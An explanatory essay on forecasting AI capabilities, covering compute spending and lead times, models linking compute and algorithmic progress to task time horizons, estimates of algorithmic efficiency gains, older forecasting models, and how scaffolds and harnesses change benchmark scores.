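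Building at this scale also takes longer. A company can rent chips almost at once and buy them in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of delay. Investors want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so slower projects also slow investment. If OpenAI kept growing at its 2025 rate, its computing equipment would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects the longer delays to push that date to around 2035.

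*AI in 2030* examines whether the inputs can be supplied, while the forecast of delays predicts how quickly investors will pay for them, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The delays also apply to a company's whole stock of chips, and training runs can grow faster than that stock for a year or two if the company moves chips over from other work.

OpenAI had shown no slowdown by mid-2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified in May that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is about three times its 2025 spending.

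However, OpenAI has been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total, and their computing power keeps growing fourfold a year while the total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than the chip industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

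Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. On this evidence, a base case can reasonably include fast growth through about 2027, but it needs an explicit assumption about how much growth slows after that.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a compute slowdown would delay longer time horizons. They begin with the horizon Y as a function F of effective compute:

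Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. In terms of growth rates, this becomes

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A),

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

They then need a rule for how algorithms improve. They borrow one from the economics of innovation, with experimental compute E as the only input:

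dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow quickly, E^λ grows faster than A^β, and algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β is growing just as fast. From then on, the growth rate of A equals λ/β times the growth rate of E. At present rates of compute growth, this adjustment takes only months.

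The last step is to assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, R = C + E. Both then grow at the same rate as R, and the formula becomes

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

Time-horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, provided ε stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it has, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster doesn't need to know ε, λ or β separately, since past growth already gives their combined effect:

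future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. A 207-day doubling time for the horizon would then become 414 days.

A slowdown in compute growth has a much stronger effect in Whitfill and colleagues' model than in a forecast that treats algorithms as a separate trend. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the rate they estimate. If compute growth falls to twofold and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the growth rate of effective compute falls by only 26%. In their model it falls by 50%, because companies with fewer chips for experiments also find better algorithms more slowly.

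### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for any fixed set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families in which the models differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. They ran Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from its scores on other benchmarks.

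A single slope fitted to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained most of the variation that the starting levels left over (R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use the extra compute in the largest. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

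The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. A straight line within each family is also consistent with other models in which ε is constant, so the test can't show whether experiments alone drive algorithmic progress.

### What the slowdown does to the forecast

For future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the plain trend.

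A slowdown delays harder targets longer because more progress toward them remains when it begins. If growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due at the start of 2029 will take three more years instead of one, arriving two years late. A milestone that was due at the start of 2031 will take nine more years instead of three, arriving six years late.

The 2033 date already looks too late. Even METR's slow trend since 2019, continued from the latest models, reaches a one-month horizon by February 2028, about when the planned slowdown begins. The slowdown would then hardly delay this milestone, though it could still delay longer horizons or higher reliability by years.

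The faster growth in time horizons is also a problem for the model. According to Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons doubled about once for each doubling of OpenAI's compute up to 2025. But horizons have doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023, while OpenAI's compute doubled about twice a year in 2024 and 2025, so the ratio is now closer to 1.4. This comparison is rough because the recent compute figure includes chips that serve customers. If companies got the extra growth by moving chips into agent training, that would violate the model's assumption of constant shares, and the ratio should fall back once they have few chips left to move. If the higher ratio lasts, a slowdown in compute would still cut horizon growth by the same percentage, but from a faster pace.

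### Errors in both directions

The model leaves out researchers, both human and AI, so it excludes any feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested a version that includes human staff. They gave labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and used OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

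This check is less reassuring than it looks, because it relies on the staff growing slowly. With the same weights, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to fully offset the slowdown. A company can't hire people that fast, but it might reach that rate by using AI systems to do the research. Those systems need chips, so a compute slowdown would limit them too.

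Leaving out AI labour biases the forecast towards lower capability, while assuming a constant ε may bias it towards higher capability. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grows, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved slightly, to 0.972, and the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Such a large change in the delay for so small a change in fit is a good reason to treat the published dates as a scenario. The researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative.

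### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans several times since that forecast. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion on reserve servers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. In February 2026 the company gave investors a much lower figure, about $600 billion by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*.

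By July the projection was about $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. A company presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion. Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure includes infrastructure, so part of the increase since February may come from a broader definition.

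In the Whitfill model, annual growth matters much more than the total. If OpenAI spent 43% more every year, its compute would be only about half a doubling ahead. The table starts from Brockman's $50 billion for 2026 and shows the constant annual growth that would produce each total by the end of 2030. It also assumes that chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year, the historical rate Epoch AI gives. The last column compares the result with fourfold growth in compute, on a logarithmic scale.

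| Planned total, 2026–2030 | Spending growth a year | Compute growth a year | Share of the recent growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 45% | 1.9-fold | 46% |
| $750 billion | 57% | 2.0-fold | 51% |
| $856 billion | 65% | 2.1-fold | 55% |

Even under the largest plan, compute growth would fall to little more than half its recent rate.

Actual growth will probably be less even, fast at first and slow later. Early in 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in all through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. That leaves an average of about $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. A press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* gives a similar pattern, with $121 billion for research compute in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less in 2030. If spending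 stays flat, compute grows only through better chips, at about a fifth of its recent rate. These yearly figures seem to be older than the July plans, in which spending may flatten less.

OpenAI also may not be able to carry out its plans. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and the money it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the year's cash burn roughly 80% above an earlier figure. The brokerage Bernstein calculated that OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts total $614 billion through 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Delays or cancellations could lower that total.

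### The compute path in the AI Futures model

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that through December 2027 the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold a year, so the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. Separating supply from share shows how long this growth can last, since a company that starts with an eighth of the world's compute and increases its share 1.5-fold a year would have all of it in about five years.

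For the AI Futures model, which followed in December 2025, the group assumed slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 instead of January 2027. This slower growth accounts for about one year of the delay. Another year comes from counting experimental compute as an input to research, which the earlier model left out.

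In the AI Futures model, as in Whitfill and colleagues' work, scarce chips slow the search for better algorithms, but a compute slowdown delays progress less. This is because human and AI labour also contribute to research, and because in Lifland's median case each doubling of the time horizon needs less additional effective compute than the one before. Two forecasters who expect the same chip purchases up to 2035 could therefore still differ by years on when AI will reach a given time horizon.

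## Better algorithms and new training methods

Forecasters who agree about future chip purchases can still disagree about how much AI companies will get out of each chip. Most forecasters express gains from better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, based on how much less training compute a later model needs to reach the same performance. This multiplier is the algorithmic part of effective compute.

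The multiplier covers anything that saves training compute, including better training data. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

### What the published rates measure

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the standard estimate of about threefold a year. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, showing how well each model predicted the next word of some standard texts. They then fitted a formula for the prediction error L:

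L = A / (N × e^(gT))^α + B / (D × e^(hT))^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and T is the number of years since the start. The rates g and h describe how much more effective the same N and D become each year, and the other letters are constants. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not anything companies do to the model afterwards.

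Epoch AI's later estimate is based on what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score S for each model. They related it to training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

In this equation, k is how much extra compute adds to a model's score, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the Llama family used. When the researchers tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of about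 9 a year.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks. From 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average over the levels. The paper's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

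Similar estimates can also be misleading, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Two concern the compute used to train a model, and the third the compute used to run it.

Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author admits that the guess might change from day to day, which seems about the right level of confidence.

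### Four years at each rate

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 625-fold in four years. The table multiplies this by the algorithmic gain at each rate. The last column shows how long effective compute takes to grow 50,625-fold, the four-year gain at the slowest rate.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Gain over four years | Effective compute after four years | Months to a 50,625-fold increase |
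|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 81 | 50,625 | 48 |
| 6-fold | 1,296 | 810,000 | 38 |
| 16-fold (catch-up, median) | 65,536 | about 41 million | 30 |
| 60-fold (catch-up, average) | about 13 million | about 8 billion | 23 |

Compute contributes more of the increase than algorithms do when algorithms improve threefold a year, but less when they improve sixfold. The gain over four years is about 800 times larger at 16-fold than at 3-fold, but the target arrives only 18 months sooner because effective compute grows exponentially in every row.

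These dates assume that the forecaster defines the target as a fixed amount of effective compute. The choice of rate matters much less to a forecaster who extends a trend in capability, as the 2025 Epoch AI figures show. The next table gives the yearly rise in the capability score calculated from those figures, first with compute growing fivefold a year and then with compute held constant.

| Llama family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic gain a year | Rise in score, compute growing 5-fold | Rise in score, compute constant |
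|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The three families give almost the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace, although one implies 4-fold algorithmic progress and another 20-fold. The past rise in capability is known, so if algorithms contributed more of it, compute must have contributed less. How that rise is divided between algorithms and compute affects the forecast only if compute growth changes.

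A forecaster therefore shouldn't take the algorithmic rate from one study and the value of compute from another. Combining the 20-fold rate with Llama 2's k of 0.20 would give a rise of 0.92 a year, more than 1.5 times the figure in any row of the table.

### Why the catch-up rate doesn't fit a frontier forecast

MIRI's rate describes how quickly a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after someone has reached it. Forecasting the best models instead requires estimating how much algorithmic improvements will advance the frontier. Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know the result is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.

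Developers who are behind can also use the leader's model to train their own, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT using only 3% of its training compute. A catch-up estimate would count that as a gain of more than 30-fold, even though it didn't help anybody train a model better than BERT.

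The frontier has also risen too slowly for the highest catch-up rate to apply to it. With the average k of 0.168 and compute growing fivefold a year, 60-fold algorithmic progress would raise the capability score by 0.96 a year. Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A 16-fold rate would give 0.74, which is also too high. With Llama 3.1's lower k, it would give 0.53, so 16-fold progress at the frontier can't be ruled out. But a forecaster who used that rate would also have to use a lower k, which reduces the estimated gain from compute.

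The catch-up estimate is also noisy because each score level contains only a handful of record-setting models. The estimated yearly gain is about twofold at one level and 30,000-fold at another. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a similar problem in image recognition, where the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months and the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.7 months.

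In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high average on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute relative to their performance. The author repeated the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim. Two other objections held up better. One is that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. The other is that newer models do more of their computing while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out.

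Even so, the critic agreed that catch-up progress is much faster than threefold a year. The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting when smaller companies can train a model as good as today's best.

### Gains that grow with compute

Using a single multiplier for algorithmic progress assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with older and newer methods. Most of the individual changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the saving hardly depended on size.

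The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM, an earlier type of network, to reach one level of performance. At a more demanding level, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the saving would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds another 3.7-fold saving. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

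The measured rate of progress then depends on which old model a researcher compares with. Suppose companies keep training the same modern design with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithmic gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain transformer. Because the design stays the same, the 63% comes entirely from larger training runs.

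A forecaster can count the same gain twice. An estimate of the value of extra compute, if measured on current transformers, already includes the transformers' growing advantage over older designs. Adding a rate of algorithmic progress measured against those older designs counts that advantage again.

Scale dependence also matters if compute growth slows. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain of 63% a year implies that the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, the advantage would grow by only 27% a year, and a forecaster who kept the 63% rate would be too optimistic. In the Whitfill model, algorithmic progress also slows when compute growth slows, but the cause is a shortage of chips for experiments.

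The 2024 estimate of threefold a year may have this problem. Ho and colleagues used the same exponents α and β for old and new designs, so an advantage that grows with scale could be mistaken for progress over time. They warned about scale dependence, and versions of their formula with changing exponents fitted the data about equally well. The 2025 estimate takes k from transformers only, which avoids most of the problem with the LSTM comparison. But there was too little data to test whether later gains depend on scale, and the estimate assumes that they don't.

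Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but limited, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude of compute to get the 352-fold figure. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which improved data probably explains better than scale dependence does.

### How much comes from better data

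In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the contribution of data directly. They trained small models with combinations of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data reduced the training compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

Multiplying the two would give 44-fold, but the best joint estimate is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of individual methods to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress will therefore overestimate it.

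Patel and Han don't think their 1.57-fold figure contradicts the usual threefold rate. Their models were too small to show many of the gains that appear at larger scale, and their benchmarks covered little coding or problem-solving.

The result still affects what a base case should assume. Most of the datasets in the experiment were filtered versions of the same web pages, and companies can't keep getting large gains from filtering the same text. Continued progress would depend on other sources, such as text written by AI models, which the experiment didn't cover. A forecaster who extends the past rate of algorithmic progress assumes that those sources will work about as well. A possible data shortage is one reason Eli Lifland's final forecast is later than the output of the AI Futures model.

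### Methods nobody has invented yet

Forecasters most often account for undiscovered methods by extending the past trend, which assumes that discoveries continue at their usual rate. Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested giving each year some chance that the slope of the trend changes. The most cautious forecasters model only known methods, which makes their assumptions easy to check but leaves out any gains from future inventions.

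Reasoning models offer a test of these approaches. Reinforcement learning trains them to work through a problem at length before answering, so they rely on inference scaling. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from the start of that month. They deliberately chose the worst moment for a forecaster who didn't know reasoning models were coming. The extended trend was only slightly too low over the next year, even though every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

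The error was small partly because reasoning was a moderate gain relative to the trend. Epoch AI's article cites an estimate that reasoning improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as roughly 10 times more training compute would have. With the average k, that equals 0.39 on the capability scale, or about eight months of ordinary frontier progress. The trend already included earlier surprises of this kind. A forecast restricted to the methods in use in August 2024 would have missed the whole gain. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast missed most of it because it left out inference scaling.

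Extrapolation does worse in this test if the forecast starts a little earlier. Ho and colleagues also searched for a break in the trend and found one around April 2024, when the rise in the capability score went from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. A forecaster who had extended the old slope from there would have been about 0.5 too low after 18 months. Since the break came before o1, reasoning models can't have caused all of it. The break may not be real, because the same search falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

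#### The chance of a change in slope

Kokotajlo's approach would have allowed for such a break, but it requires estimating how likely one is. If progress has a 20% chance each year of a single, permanent doubling in speed, the median arrival time for a target eight years away on the current trend falls to 5.5 years. For a target four years away, it falls only to 3.5 years. The approach therefore changes forecasts most for distant targets. A fair version would also include the chance that progress slows down.

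The 20% is close to what a simple count gives. If the transformer (2017), Chinchilla scaling (2022) and reasoning models (2024) were the major changes between 2012 and 2024, one arrived every four years on average. But three events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from one every 19 years to one every 16 months. The count also depends on judging in hindsight which changes were major.

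A bigger problem is that the trend already includes the effects of past discoveries, so only an unusually large or early one should change its slope. If just one of the three did so, the chance of another is about 8% a year, which changes the early tail of the forecast but not the median for either target.

Research on other kinds of algorithms gives some reason to expect fewer discoveries over time. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found that researchers across computer science discovered 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34% of the families already known, and that both rates fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, or researchers may have found the easy improvements first. It's unclear how far this slowdown applies to AI, where spending on research has grown much faster.

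New training methods may also depend on the other inputs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks before the training began. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If this is right, a forecaster should expect some new methods to become useful only once models reach a certain level of capability, so a compute slowdown would delay those methods too.

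On this evidence, the usual rate is the best base case for the next few years. A possible change in that rate belongs in the range around the base case, or in a separate scenario if the target is far away.

### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

Older forecasts show how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a predicted date. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She based several estimates on biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the amount evolution needed to produce the brain. The medians ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations with 2020 algorithms. She then predicted when somebody could afford the training, as better algorithms reduced the compute required, chips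 improved and spending grew.

Her main evidence on algorithms came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, with the compute requirement halving every two to three and a half years, partly because researchers can improve faster on a benchmark they are measuring than on the broader abilities that matter. She also capped total improvement at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

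The cap on improvement can matter as much as the rate. In one of her middle estimates, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ operations, halves every two years, and can fall at most 1,000-fold. It falls 32-fold by 2030 and reaches the cap around 2040. If it halves every eight months instead, it reaches the cap around the end of 2026. Without a cap, it would fall about 33,000-fold by 2030 at that rate. A forecaster who updates only the rate therefore changes the estimate much less than one who updates both the rate and the cap.

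Cotra's median date was 2050. Epoch AI reports that the writer Scott Alexander has argued this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress, and that her own recent estimate is probably in the 2030s. Kokotajlo recalls getting a median of about 2030 from her original spreadsheet by replacing her inputs with ones he found more plausible. Critics object that a model which can give either 2030 or 2050 mostly reflects its user's intuitions. That objection was fair in 2020, when there was little data on algorithmic progress in language models. It is now weaker for algorithmic progress, though estimates still differ widely.

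Epoch AI published a similar model in 2023. It took the rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision, adjusted it for the difference between fields, and capped the total gain, with a median cap of about 160,000-fold. Its median date for transformative AI was 2029, compared with Cotra's 2050. The faster algorithmic rate explains only part of that difference, because the model also used a different method to set the compute requirement. Epoch AI presented the result as an illustration of what past trends imply, not as the researchers' final judgement.

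Tom Davidson's takeoff model uses a compute requirement like Cotra's but doesn't fix the future rate of algorithmic progress. In the model, human and AI researchers produce better algorithms, further improvements get harder to find, and AI does a growing share of the work. When Davidson built the model, his inputs gave a date of 2040 for AI that can do everything people can do at work. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

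Since the update changes several inputs together, the shift of roughly a decade doesn't show how much algorithms alone contributed. Measuring that requires testing each parameter separately. In a model of this kind, a higher historical rate of algorithmic progress also increases how much AI researchers are predicted to speed up progress, because it implies that the same number of researchers achieved more than the forecaster had thought. But if much of the past gain came from running a few scale-dependent methods with more compute, the forecaster has credited researchers with progress that came from larger training runs.

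## Tools, agent software and effort spent on getting results

After training ends, developers and users can still get better results from the same model by giving it tools, clearer instructions, better software to work in, or more computing power while it works. Every score in a trend line comes from one such setup, so a forecaster who extends the trend also assumes some level of effort on the setup in future tests. In one recent test, changing the setup raised a model's score by more than 35 percentage points.

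### How the same model gets a higher score

Tools let a model hand over work it does badly. A model that makes mistakes in long sums can send them to a calculator, and one that writes programs can run them and read the error messages. Prompts change how the model approaches a task, for example by including a few solved problems or an instruction to reason step by step. For longer jobs, a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, stores notes and starts another attempt if the first fails.

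Repeated attempts are the simplest way to use more computing power at run time. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and somebody has to recognise the correct answer. Automatic tests can do this for programs, but most office work has no such test.

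A better model can make the extra attempts unnecessary. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to succeed with one attempt per task than Claude Opus 4.1 was with ten. With ten attempts, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

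ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does, so a fair comparison has to use scores from the same setting.

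| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning setting, the second harness scored between 36 and 81 points higher than the Standard harness. Raising the setting from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the other. A forecaster therefore can't measure the two gains separately and add them to the Standard harness's low-setting score of 17.5%, because 17.5 + 45 + 81 comes to more than 143%. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so better elicitation doesn't always require more computing power.

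OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar jump in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

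OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings it offers its customers, since it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize wants a neutral harness so that it can compare companies fairly, and thinks an AI with general human-level ability should manage with one. The higher score is the better starting point for forecasting what the best products will do, but measuring a trend requires using the same harness throughout.

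Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did the same. When both models used the Standard harness, the rise from Sol to Astra was 55 points instead of 92. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the mismatched scores would credit the model with 37 points that came from better software.

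### From release date to Elo to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this problem in February 2025 by making one forecast for a simple, uniform scaffold and another for the best public scaffolds. Both forecasts have two steps. The first is a straight line fitted to the best models at each date:

Elo = c × release date + d

The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons. The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 1:

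score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's method, and c, d, e and f are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The S-shaped curve keeps the score from passing 100%. Using Elo as an intermediate measure also lets the first step include models that nobody has run on the agent benchmark.

The researchers backtested this method and five others on 38 models. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and predicted the best scores in the next one. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across several benchmarks.

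| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

PC-1 did slightly better than Elo, but it requires a full set of benchmark results for every model, while Elo ratings are public for almost all leading models. Companies no longer disclose training compute for most leading models, so the release date was the practical input.

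The backtest covered 38 models, but some test periods lasted only two months, so the results give little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and none involved an agent working with tools. Elo can also be a poor guide to agent skills. OpenAI's o1-mini had a higher rating than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1306 against 1284), but with the simple scaffold it solved only 18% of SWE-bench Verified, while Sonnet solved 33%.

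### Low and high elicitation

For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages, and the scaffold deleted the oldest ones when the context window filled up. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, almost twice as much as the simple scaffold did. Leading scaffolds for the benchmark often gave the model separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again.

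That difference equaled well over a year of expected progress in models. The low-elicitation forecast is 54% for January 2026 and 90% for January 2028, and an S-curve through those two points reaches 62% around May 2026. The forecast therefore implied that a user with the simple scaffold would wait about 19 months after Sonnet's release for a result that a better scaffold already gave.

The high-elicitation forecast combined the simple-scaffold results with scores from public leaderboards. It predicts the best public scores, but the scaffold changes at almost every data point, so the curve mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

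The two Cybench forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55% and 66%. The researchers thought this was probably because people had put far less work into scaffolds for Cybench than for SWE-bench. If so, the high case reflects only the effort people have made so far, and a determined group might achieve much more.

The researchers made no high case for RE-Bench because nobody had published results with better elicitation to fit one to. METR had supplied the results they used, which covered eight models, without spending much effort on elicitation. The single forecast was a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the researchers warned that it might be too low.

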